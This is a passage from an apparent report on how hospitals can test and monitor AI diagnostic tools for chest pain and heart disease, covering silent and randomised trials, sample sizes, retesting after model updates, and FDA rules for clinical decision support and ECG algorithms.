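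The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Other changes over those months are harder to rule out because the centres did not introduce the tool at randomly chosen times. The patients who had unassisted colonoscopies may also have been different after the tool was introduced. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss persists or whether doctors recover after a period without AI.

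Such a loss would matter most when the tool is unavailable or wrong. In a separate randomised trial, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40% to 55%, so a hospital that always has the tool running might still detect more adenomas than it would without it.

In its 2026 position statement, *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, the British Society of Echocardiography warns that operators who do not actively supervise AI may come to rely on it too much and make more errors. The concern is reasonable, but the colonoscopy result is weak evidence for it. Spotting a growth on a moving image is a visual task, while differential diagnosis depends more on recalling diseases and weighing findings, so doctors might lose one skill faster than the other.

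Cardiology should be a good place to study whether using a diagnostic tool weakens clinicians' own skills, because it has had computerised ECG readings for decades. But the change rates in Los Angeles can't settle this, because the software improved over the same period. A department could test its clinicians without the tool on ECGs and chest pain cases, once before they start using it and then every few months, with new cases of similar difficulty each time. To rule out other causes of a decline, it would need a comparison group that starts using the tool later, preferably chosen at random. Trainees need to be compared with earlier trainees at the same stage, because a doctor who has used the tool since medical school has no score from before using it.

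## Testing in live care and after each model update

Written cases can show how doctors respond to wrong advice. They can't show how often a tool will be wrong about a hospital's own patients, whether its advice will arrive in time, or whether patients will do better. A hospital can find out in four stages:

| Stage | What it adds | What to record | What should stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Accuracy on local patients and local notes | Every input and output with its time, and the final diagnosis | Misses of a dangerous disease above a limit set in advance |
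| Supervised use | How clinicians use the advice, and whether it comes in time | Diagnosis and plan before and after the advice | Advice that harms a patient, or would have done so without the supervisor |
| Randomised comparison | Whether patients do better than they would without the tool | Missed diagnoses, time to treatment, tests and deaths in both groups | More serious harm in the group with the tool |
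| Monitoring | Rare harms and changes over time | Tool version, alerts, responses and later diagnoses | A rising miss rate, or an update that nobody has tested |

Before each stage of testing, the hospital should write down its limits for an acceptable result, because a team that has spent months on a tool may find reasons to excuse a bad one.

### Silent trials on local patients

A silent trial runs the tool on live patients' data but hides its output from the treating clinicians. Because the tool can't affect anyone's care, the hospital can include every patient with chest pain. The tool also has to work with the notes as they stand at that moment, with all their gaps and abbreviations.

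Local abbreviations and conditions can cause unexpected errors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 uses of AI Consult, a tool that comments on clinicians' notes. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, built it on GPT-4o. The tool hallucinated in 3.4% of cases. For example, clinicians wrote "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the tool read it as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although slightly lower readings are normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. The tool was already live, but a silent trial could have revealed the same faults. Cardiology notes also contain ambiguous abbreviations, such as "PE", which can mean pulmonary embolism, pericardial effusion or physical examination.

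Equipment matters too if the tool reads ECG signals. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz warn of "catastrophic performance drops" when a model moves to a site with different ECG machines.

The hospital needs to follow up every patient for several weeks, including those sent home, or it will count a missed dissection as a correct answer. Because acute aortic syndromes are rare, the hospital should also test the tool on confirmed cases from past years, giving it only what the notes contained when each patient arrived.

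Before the trial starts, somebody has to decide whether to intervene if the hidden output lists dissection for a patient whom the doctor is about to send home. A clinician outside the treating team could check such warnings immediately. The treating team would then learn of the output for a few patients, and the trial should count those patients separately.

### Supervised use by a few clinicians

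Once clinicians can see a model's advice, someone needs to monitor what happens. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of AMIE that interviews patients by text. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model than the one in the Stanford trial. One hundred patients of a Boston clinic used it up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE gave patients possible diagnoses, and their clinicians received the conversation and a summary.

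A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen and had to interrupt if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if AMIE caused serious distress, if its conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician corrected any errors with the patient. Nobody had to interrupt a conversation, but with only 100 patients, the true rate of such interruptions could still be as high as about 3%. Clinic staff had also excluded anyone who needed emergency care, so the result provides little evidence about AMIE's safety for patients with acute chest pain.

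AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first three suggestions included it in 75%. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's record eight weeks later. Clinicians received AMIE's list before the appointment, so AMIE may have influenced the diagnoses the researchers used to score it. A silent trial avoids this problem because clinicians don't see the model's suggestions.

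Supervised use can also reveal practical faults. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of AI Consult, which checks notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge. When Penda's staff sat with clinicians in the first month, they found that the tool had slowed because so many people were using it at once. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

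In earlier tests, advice came too late if the tool waited until the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, because the clinician had already explained the plan. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. In an emergency department, a warning about dissection would also come too late if it appeared after a nurse had given heparin.

Penda's experience also shows why outsiders should judge safety. Its own quality team audited 100 uses of the first version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. The later review of 1,469 uses found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 uses would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for harm, although they may also have looked at different kinds of requests.

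The later review compared each note before and after the advice, which is the right record to keep. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared at least in part in the final note. The reviewers had safety concerns about 547 of the original notes, and the tool's advice reduced the risk in only 118 of these (22%). Follow-up found no harm to patients from the bad advice.

### Randomised trials of language models

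A supervised pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients would have done as well without the tool. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomised 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals into three groups. Two groups used a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist, one alone and one with help from staff. PreA took a history and wrote the specialist a report with suggested diagnoses and tests. The third group did not use PreA, and their specialists received only the patient's age and sex.

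Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes for those who didn't use it. Doctors and patients also gave better ratings with PreA. The trial didn't measure whether the doctors' diagnoses were correct, so it can't rule out that doctors missed more disease in the shorter consultations.

The researchers checked whether doctors copied PreA by training a classifier to distinguish 576 notes written with PreA's help from 300 written without it. The classifier's F1 score was 0.57, about what a coin toss would achieve with this mix of notes. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers had doctors read the report on the patient's phone specifically to prevent copying. The classifier might also miss cases where a doctor accepted PreA's diagnosis and typed it in different words.

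PreA's diagnosis matched the doctor's in 67% of the assisted cases. Most of the rest had no diagnosis in the doctor's note, so open disagreement was rare. Doctors may have followed PreA, or they may have reached the same answer themselves. The researchers could have separated these explanations by having the control patients use PreA too and hiding its reports from the doctors.

Penda's studies came closer to measuring diagnosis. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult in early 2025. Outside physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with AI Consult, or about one fewer for every 18 visits. However, two physicians who rated the same note often disagreed about whether it contained a diagnostic error (their agreement was 0.23, where 0 is chance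 and 1 is perfect). The tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which may look more accurate even when the patient's care is the same. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and helped analyse it.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health by randomising 103 Penda clinicians, who saw 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others.

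After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which leans towards a benefit, although the raw rates lean slightly the other way. Uneven recruitment may explain the reversal. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients seen with the tool and 401 seen without it, while another contributed 90 and 585. Experts again gave higher ratings to notes written with AI Consult, including the diagnoses in them. A hospital that measured only the quality of notes would have concluded that the tool worked, even though the trial had not shown a clear benefit to patients.

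Only 5% of the patients in this trial had a cardiovascular diagnosis, and AI Consult made no clear difference to how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure. It can still help with heart disease in individual cases. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy whose clinician thought he had a cold. AI Consult flagged his fast pulse and recommended that she check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. A single child whom the tool helped or harmed would barely change the average in a trial of 9,691 patients.

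### ECG algorithms with stronger evidence

Researchers have tested ECG algorithms in larger trials, some of which measured new diagnoses, treatment times or deaths. These algorithms are not language models, but the trials are examples of stronger evidence for a cardiac diagnostic tool.

The EAGLE trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), randomised 120 American primary care teams to test an algorithm that looks for signs of a weak left ventricle in routine ECGs. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported a trial of the same approach in hospital patients in Taiwan. A third trial, in Nigeria, used an algorithm with a digital stethoscope and ECG to look for heart weakness in pregnant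 women and new mothers. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* pooled the three trials and found 36% more new diagnoses with the algorithms (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%).

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial of an algorithm that warned physicians about hospital patients at high risk of dying. The trial measured deaths. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial of alerts for ST-elevation heart attacks.

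| Trial | Patients | Result with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Weak left ventricle, US primary care (EAGLE) | 22,641 | More new diagnoses |
| Weak left ventricle, Taiwanese hospital | 13,631 | More new diagnoses, but no difference in deaths |
| Pregnant women and new mothers, Nigeria | About 1,200 | Weak left ventricle found in 4.1%, compared with 2.0% |
| Heart attack alerts, Taiwan | 43,234 | Artery opened 82 minutes after arrival, compared with 96 |
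| Alerts about risk of death | 15,965 | 3.6% died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% |

The last result amounts to about one fewer death for every 140 patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, found no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its main result. The benefit occurred mainly in patients whom the algorithm had labelled high-risk, as expected if the alerts caused it. Caution is still warranted because several of the researchers declared a financial interest in the system. The same physicians also treated patients with and without alerts, so an alert could have drawn their attention away from someone in the control group.

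More diagnoses do not guarantee better health, and *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese hospital trial was designed to show a benefit to patients. But both trials found more disease without increasing the total number of echocardiograms, which suggests that the alerts helped clinicians choose the right people to test.

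### Why one fixed output is easier to test

EAGLE's algorithm screened for one condition, low ejection fraction, which a single test, an echocardiogram, could confirm or rule out. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, clinicians received an email suggesting an echocardiogram after a positive result, with reminders if they neither ordered one nor gave a reason. Researchers could count the positive results, the echocardiograms and the confirmed cases. The algorithm also ran in the control group without showing clinicians the results, so researchers could compare patients with the same result whose clinicians did and didn't see it.

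No single reference test can check every diagnosis from a language model that can name any disease. If the model lists embolism, dissection and myocarditis, the patient might need two differently timed CT scans and a cardiac MRI to check all three. Two doctors may also ask about the same patient in different ways and get different lists. A trial therefore tests the model together with the questions its doctors asked, and doctors elsewhere may ask worse ones.

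A tool is easier to test when part of its output is limited to fixed choices. AI Consult writes free-text comments, but it must also choose green, yellow or red, so Penda can count the colours. A chest pain tool could be required to answer one fixed question for every patient, such as whether to scan the aorta before giving an anticoagulant. It could still offer a full list of diagnoses.

Atman Health's first product will adjust heart failure drugs. According to the company, as reported by Hodson (2026), a language model reads the records and talks to patients, while a separate rule-based engine makes the clinical decisions. The engine contains more than 9,000 explicit criteria and keeps the logic behind each recommendation. Atman plans a silent study at one centre before it asks the US Food and Drug Administration for authorisation.

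Testers can check such an engine rule by rule, because the same inputs always produce the same recommendation. But the language model can supply a wrong input. If it overlooks a raised potassium level, the engine may recommend a drug that raises potassium further. The silent study should therefore score the model's reading of the records separately from the engine's decisions. This approach may be harder to use for differential diagnosis, because nobody has a complete set of rules for what could explain a patient's chest pain.

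### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether a tool lowers diagnostic errors from 10% of patients to 8%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference by chance and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of patients in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

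This assumes that the trial randomises individual patients. Clinicians could then apply lessons from assisted cases to unassisted ones, as in the AMIE trial. Penda's clinicians apparently learned from their tool, AI Consult. The share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see it, and hardly changed among those who could not.

Randomising whole clinics reduces this carry-over but requires more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. With 50 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.02, the number must increase by a factor called the design effect:

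1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98

Each group now needs about 6,350 patients from 127 clinics. The same adjustment reduced EAGLE's 22,641 patients to the equivalent of 12,216 in the pooled analysis.

Unreliable scoring can be even more expensive. If reviewers miss 20% of real errors and wrongly report an error in 10% of correct diagnoses, true error rates of 10% and 8% will appear as 17% and 15.6%. The difference shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.4, so a trial that randomises individual patients needs about 10,900 patients in each group instead of 3,200. Paying for a good reference diagnosis may cost less than recruiting the extra patients.

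None of these trials would be large enough to study aortic dissection. A group of 6,350 patients with chest pain would include only six or seven with an acute aortic syndrome. To detect a fall in missed cases from 20% to 10%, each group would need 196 patients with the disease, which would take about 192,000 visits. Simulations suggested that the Kenyan researchers would also need more than 100,000 patients to study deaths and hospital admissions. For such rare events, hospitals will have to rely on tests with confirmed cases and on pooled monitoring data.

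### Extra tests and delayed treatment

A tool that suggests every diagnosis will score well in a trial that counts only correct diagnoses. Take the earlier example of 9,800 chest pain visits and ten acute aortic syndromes, about eight of which doctors would recognise without a tool. Suppose a tool suggests dissection in 5% of visits, including all ten cases, and doctors scan every patient it flags. They will do 490 scans, of which 480 will show no aortic syndrome. The tool therefore adds two diagnoses, with up to 240 extra negative scans for each.

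That may be worthwhile for a disease that kills so quickly. But the scans use radiation and contrast dye, take up a scanner that other patients need, and reveal unrelated abnormalities that lead to further tests. In *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026) interviewed 12 Swedish physicians, who raised the same concern about ECG algorithms. The physicians also wanted hospitals to introduce such tools in steps, so that staff could catch early errors.

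Some of the 480 patients without an aortic syndrome will be having a heart attack, and a scan will delay their treatment. The trial should report the average time taken to open the artery in patients with ST elevation, and also how many of them waited longer than the 90-minute goal, because a few long delays barely change an average. It should also count cases of bleeding after anticoagulants and patients who returned within 30 days with a disease the doctor had missed.

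Someone independent has to review these numbers while a trial is running. In the randomised trial in Kenya, an outside safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. Researchers had to report every death and other serious event to the board within 48 hours. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 reported events to AI Consult.

### Monitoring after the trial

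A tool that did well in a trial may do worse a year later if the patients, staff or software have changed. Penda's main monitoring measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last response still signalled a serious problem. At first, this share was 35–40% both for clinicians who could see the warnings and for a silent group who could not. Comparing the groups showed that clinicians were mostly ignoring the tool. After Penda made the tool more reliable and began coaching clinicians, the share fell to 20% among those who could see the warnings and stayed at about 40% in the silent group.

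Penda also told clinicians how their rates compared with their colleagues' and praised those who did well. Such incentives are risky in diagnosis because a clinician might replace a sound diagnosis to clear a red warning. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits where the diagnosis was left in red, and none in the other 54%. A hospital should instead measure how often clinicians follow the model's advice when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong.

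Reviewing only the warnings would miss cases where the tool should have raised a concern but didn't. In Korom's study, reviewers found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last signal about the diagnosis was green (no concern). A hospital should therefore check a random sample of patients for whom its own tool raised no concern, and look back at every confirmed dissection, embolism and heart attack to see what the tool suggested on arrival. If its ethics committee agrees, the hospital could also hide the output in a small random share of visits, to keep comparing care with and without the tool.

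Staff also need to know who can see the tool. During the Kenyan trial, an error in the record system's settings gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult. The research team noticed and corrected it, but in routine care a similar mistake could give staff a tool they have never learned to use.

### What to retest after a change

A diagnostic tool consists of a model, its instructions, its sources and the records it receives. A change to any of these can alter its answers:

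| Change | What could go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The new model fails on cases that the old one got right | All local test cases, then a new silent trial |
| Prompt | An instruction to reduce false alarms also removes true warnings | Misses and false alarms for each dangerous disease, then a short silent run |
| Retrieval source | The tool finds an outdated guideline, or no longer finds the right passage | Questions whose answers should change, and others whose answers should not |
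| Report template | A date, measurement or heading no longer reaches the model | Whether every field arrives, then the cases that depend on it |

An update that sounds like an improvement can make a model's diagnoses worse. Before their trial, Tao and colleagues trained a copy of PreA on 515 real consultations from Chinese clinics. On simulated patients, experts rated the original's diagnoses 4.67 out of 5 and the retrained version's 2.47. The retrained version reproduced the clinics' bad habits, and in 30% of cases it failed to give a diagnosis when one was needed. A model trained on a hospital's own records could likewise reproduce the doctors' omissions. The researchers froze the original version before they enrolled any patients, so that the trial tested a single tool.

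The hospital should run the old and new versions of the model on the same cases, several times each because the answers can vary. It should compare the results case by case, because an update that corrects eight answers and makes six others wrong improves the average even if all six are missed dissections. The test set also has to be large. If an update introduces errors in 2% of cases, there is a 13% chance that none will appear in a set of 100, but only about a 0.2% chance with 300.

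A hospital can't test each update if the vendor changes the model without telling it. The contract should require notice of every change and let the hospital return to the previous version, even for changes that a regulator has approved in advance. The hospital also has to tell the vendor about its own changes, such as a new troponin test with a different normal range.

Trial results also become outdated. The Kenyan trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for that time. A newer model will probably make fewer mistakes, but clinicians may respond to it differently. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning than with a ranked list. If an update changes how the tool presents its answers, the hospital should also repeat the supervised stage, even if the new version passes every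 test of the model alone.

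## What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

A hospital in the United States can buy diagnostic software that no regulator has reviewed. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from the rules for medical devices. Such software gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency interprets the exemption. It is dated 29 January and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows which tools FDA intends to regulate.

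### The four criteria

Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
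4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely primarily on the software.

Cardiology software can easily fail the first criterion. FDA treats an ECG waveform as a pattern, but a clinician's written description of the same ECG as medical information. It accepts laboratory values as input for a differential diagnosis, but counts a series of troponin readings over 24 hours as a pattern when software uses them to estimate the size of a heart attack. Doctors often compare two troponin readings taken an hour or two apart, and a language model given the patient's record will receive both. FDA acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements but does not say where two readings fall.

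The fourth criterion is probably the hardest for a language model to meet. FDA recommends that the maker describe, in plain language, the intended users and patients, the required inputs, the data behind the software and the results of its clinical studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. Such a warning would have helped the cardiologists in the Stanford trial, where AMIE misread a real change in a patient's heart as a measurement error because it did not have the test dates.

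One of the FDA's examples fails only this criterion. The software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its maker reports training it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. But clinicians can't tell which information it took from the record, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables influenced a recommendation.

A general-purpose language model could fail for the same reasons. Its training text is too large and varied for a clinician to judge how well the text represents the hospital's patients, and the reasons the model gives may not reflect how it reached an answer. None of FDA's examples describes a language model, so it is unclear how much explanation would be enough. The case is stronger for a tool that shows the line in the report and the guideline passage behind each suggestion, because FDA mentions matching a patient's data to guideline criteria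 as one way to make the logic clear.

### Applying the criteria to three cardiac tools

| Criterion | Lists diagnoses from written reports, for stable clinic patients | Reads the ECG signal | Names one urgent diagnosis from written results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Meets it | Fails | Meets it |
| 2. Medical information | Meets it | Fails | Meets it |
| 3. Recommends without directing | Meets it | Fails if it gives a specific diagnosis | Fails |
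| 4. Clinician can review the basis | Depends on the explanation | Depends on the explanation and the urgency | Fails |
| Likely status | Exempt if it meets criterion 4 | Device | Device |

The first tool closely resembles one of FDA's examples, a tool that gives a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The list of diagnoses may be ranked. FDA also describes a tool that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation. That tool would be a device if it analysed the scan itself.

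ECG-LLM answers questions about an ECG trace, so it would be a medical device however cautiously it worded its answers. Adding ECG signals to an exempt text-only assistant could also make it a regulated product.

The third tool reads only text but isn't exempt. FDA describes it as software that takes ST changes from ECG reports and cardiac enzyme results from the health record, and identifies patients who may be having a heart attack. It is a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision.

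Software that lists several diagnoses for a patient with acute chest pain might meet the third criterion. But FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A tool sold for acute chest pain is therefore probably a device even if it lists several diagnoses, while similar software for stable outpatients may be exempt.

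This distinction depends on what the maker intends the software for, but doctors may use it for something else. Before making the software available in its emergency department, a hospital should check whether the maker's stated use includes emergencies. If it doesn't, the maker may never have tested the software on emergency patients.

The exemption is also limited to software for health professionals. The version of AMIE that interviewed patients at a Boston clinic gave them possible diagnoses directly, so that function would count as a device if Google sold it in the United States.

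The status of summarising tools is less certain. FDA has previously treated software that helps with clinical documentation as administrative support, which doesn't have to meet the four criteria. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, finds it unclear how FDA views the full range of these tools. A summary can still affect treatment, as when a model changed "severe" aortic stenosis to "moderate".

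### When a tool may give a single diagnosis

FDA used to require exempt software to offer several options. Under the 2026 guidance, software may give a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. FDA calls this enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* points out that such software still technically counts as a regulated product.

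Critics' main argument for the change, as the law firm Frier Levitt describes it, was that the old rule forced developers to build artificial choices into their tools even when guidelines supported a single course. A list padded with implausible diseases wastes a clinician's time and could lead to needless tests.

There is also little evidence that the old rule protected anyone. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses more often when they came first in a list of five than when GPT-4 gave only one diagnosis. A list doesn't stop doctors from accepting a wrong first suggestion, though the study doesn't prove that lists are more dangerous.

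The main difficulty is deciding when only one option is appropriate. According to National Law Review, FDA does not explain how it will judge this. In FDA's example of a differential diagnosis, the tool may give one answer when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but FDA gives no threshold. If the software itself determines whether the alternatives are that improbable, an overconfident model will leave them out in some of the cases where a doctor most needs to see them.

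Suppose a patient has a thick, stiff heart muscle and a long history of high blood pressure. High blood pressure is a common cause, so a model might omit amyloidosis as too unlikely. The decision isn't urgent, so the fourth criterion doesn't automatically exclude the tool. A vendor that wants its tool to show single diagnoses should publish how often the correct diagnosis turned out to be a different disease.

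Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates to the guidance incremental. DocNotes' *clinical decision support* (2026) argues that they meaningfully expand what software can do without FDA oversight, and warns that explanations will vary in quality and that automation bias is real. Cooley's description seems more accurate for emergency cardiology, because software for time-critical decisions is still a device. DocNotes' concern applies more to outpatient tools, which may now show a single diagnosis without any review.

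### What FDA assumes about automation bias

The FDA counts errors of both commission and omission as automation bias, and argues that the bias increases in urgent situations because people have less time to consider other information. For this it cites a 2004 conference paper from an aeronautics institute, not a study of doctors.

The argument is plausible, but doctors who have time to review advice won't necessarily review it well. In the trial with planted errors in Pakistan, physicians had an average of more than 12 minutes per case, and their diagnoses were still much less accurate when some of the advice was wrong. The trial didn't compare hurried and unhurried physicians, so it can't test FDA's claim about urgency. But it does show a weakness in the fourth criterion, which requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, not that they catch mistakes when they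 do.

FDA recommends presenting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available, to avoid overloading the clinician. In some cases, developers may also need to test whether people can use the explanation. Covington considers this emphasis on usability much stronger than in the 2022 guidance. The advice is sensible for a tool like AMIE, whose help led to an answer that one judge called an "info dump", but a usability test should include some wrong recommendations.

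### Software that flags possible heart conditions

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. It has placed most AI-enabled devices in Class II, for moderate risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Makers usually bring a Class II device to market through a 510(k) submission, in which they argue that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo process, which creates a category that later products can use.

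The FDA created such a category for cardiology when it classified Viz HCM, software that looks for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, in a standard ECG. *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that the formal order placing this kind of software in Class II took effect on 11 September 2026, although the classification had applied since August 2023.

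The 2023 decision, FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*, covers software that uses machine learning to suggest the likelihood of a single cardiovascular condition from non-invasive measurements. The result can prompt further testing but is not a diagnosis, and the category excludes software for detecting abnormal rhythms. Makers have to meet these requirements for testing:

- The test data must come from real patients at three or more geographically diverse sites that did not supply training data.
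- The data must include enough patients from important groups to estimate accuracy for each one. These groups include people with other diseases and people tested on different equipment.
- The maker must explain how it established the reference diagnosis and report results for each site, relevant demographic group and type of equipment.
- The maker must justify its accuracy targets in light of the risks of follow-up tests.
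- The maker must show that the output is consistent across the full range of inputs, test the software and analyse its hazards.
- The maker must assess whether the intended users could misinterpret the output.

The labelling must give the test results, the patients and equipment tested, the expected minimum performance and the groups for whom the software may work less well. It must explain how to interpret the output and what follow-up is typical, and warn about recording problems that could affect the result. It must warn users not to rule out follow-up on the basis of a negative result, and state that the output does not replace a full evaluation.

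A hospital could ask for the same information about an exempt language model, even though the law doesn't require the vendor to supply it.

FDA can accept substantial error in a tool that only prompts further tests, as it did with Viz HCM. The software flagged 199 of 291 patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (68%) and falsely flagged 25 of 2,905 without it (0.9%). At the assumed prevalence of one in 500, about one in seven flagged patients would have the disease. FDA accepted this because the follow-up tests carry little risk and the disease is hard to diagnose.

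FDA names missed disease as the primary risk, then writes that the specificity is high enough to address that risk. This reasoning is odd because high specificity means few false alarms and does not measure missed disease. The software missed 92 patients, and the warning about negative results is more useful protection against such errors.

The test also had other weaknesses:

- All three hospitals were in Massachusetts, two of them in the Boston area. The software found 57.5% of cases at the third hospital, in Salem, and 70–74% at the other two.
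- It found 61% of cases in women and 75% in men.
- One cardiologist made the reference diagnosis for most patients. FDA names two sets of ECG criteria for thickened muscle among the rules the cardiologist used, so the reference may have relied partly on the same ECG that the software read.
- Some patients counted as healthy because their charts didn't mention the disease, although nobody had necessarily looked for it.

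The FDA lists over-reliance as a risk and expects makers to address it through labelling and tests with users. In Viz HCM's test, all 16 clinical users showed that they understood the output and would not rely on it for a diagnosis. This is weak evidence about behaviour in practice, because physicians in the trials with planted errors were also free to reject the advice and many still followed it.

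### A narrow stated use

On 21 August 2026, FDA (2026) cleared another ECG algorithm in the same category. Tempus ECG-PH looks for signs of raised pressure in the lung arteries, known as pulmonary hypertension. Its permitted use is far narrower than what a doctor might ask of a chatbot:

| | Tempus ECG-PH | Open-ended diagnostic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Aged 40 or over, with symptoms such as breathlessness or chest pain and no known pulmonary hypertension | Anyone the doctor asks about |
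| Input | A ten-second ECG from a compatible machine, with age and sex | Any notes or reports the doctor supplies |
| Output | Raised risk detected or not detected, or an unclassifiable ECG | Any disease, explanation or next step |
| Repeat use | Not within 12 months | As often as the doctor likes |
| Treatment | Doctors must not start treatment for the disease because of the result | May recommend treatment |
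| Invasive tests | Not on the basis of this result alone | May recommend them |

Because the algorithm has a narrow use, Tempus could test it against one condition. The company used 1,016 ECGs from three American sites and reported a sensitivity of 87.9% and a specificity of 71.5%. If 5.6% of patients have the disease, testing 1,000 people would find 49 of the 56 cases and produce about 269 false alarms, so only 15.5% of positive results would be correct.

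The FDA cleared the algorithm to detect an average pressure above 20 mmHg, but the 87.9% sensitivity covers only patients with at least 25 mmHg or a clearly abnormal echocardiogram. With the 20 mmHg threshold, sensitivity falls to 82.7%, according to the copy of the clearance documents in Innolitics' *K253699 · Tempus AI, Inc. · SAT · Aug 21, 2026 · Cardiovascular* (2026). The difference comes from 129 patients with pressures between the two thresholds. The algorithm detected 74 of them (57%), calculated by subtracting the published counts.

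The study also seems to have left out patients whose echocardiograms were neither clearly abnormal nor reassuring. These patients are probably the hardest to classify, so the algorithm may be less accurate in an ordinary clinic.

A language model that lists possible diagnoses wouldn't fit this category, which covers software that identifies one condition. If the model counted as a device, its maker might need another existing category or a new one. The maker would also have to decide which conditions to test, because accuracy for pulmonary embolism doesn't establish accuracy for aortic dissection. The maker could start with a narrower claim, such as helping emergency doctors consider five named causes of chest pain, and measure sensitivity and false alarms for each.

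### Changes that FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer make specified changes without a new submission. FDA reviews the plan, including how the manufacturer will test each change, together with the original device.

The plan for Tempus ECG-PH permits two kinds of change: retraining the algorithm on its original data combined with new data, and adding support for more models of ECG machine. Tempus must repeat the validation under the same clinical protocol, using protected test data and acceptance limits based on the cleared version. It must also update the labelling to tell users what changed.

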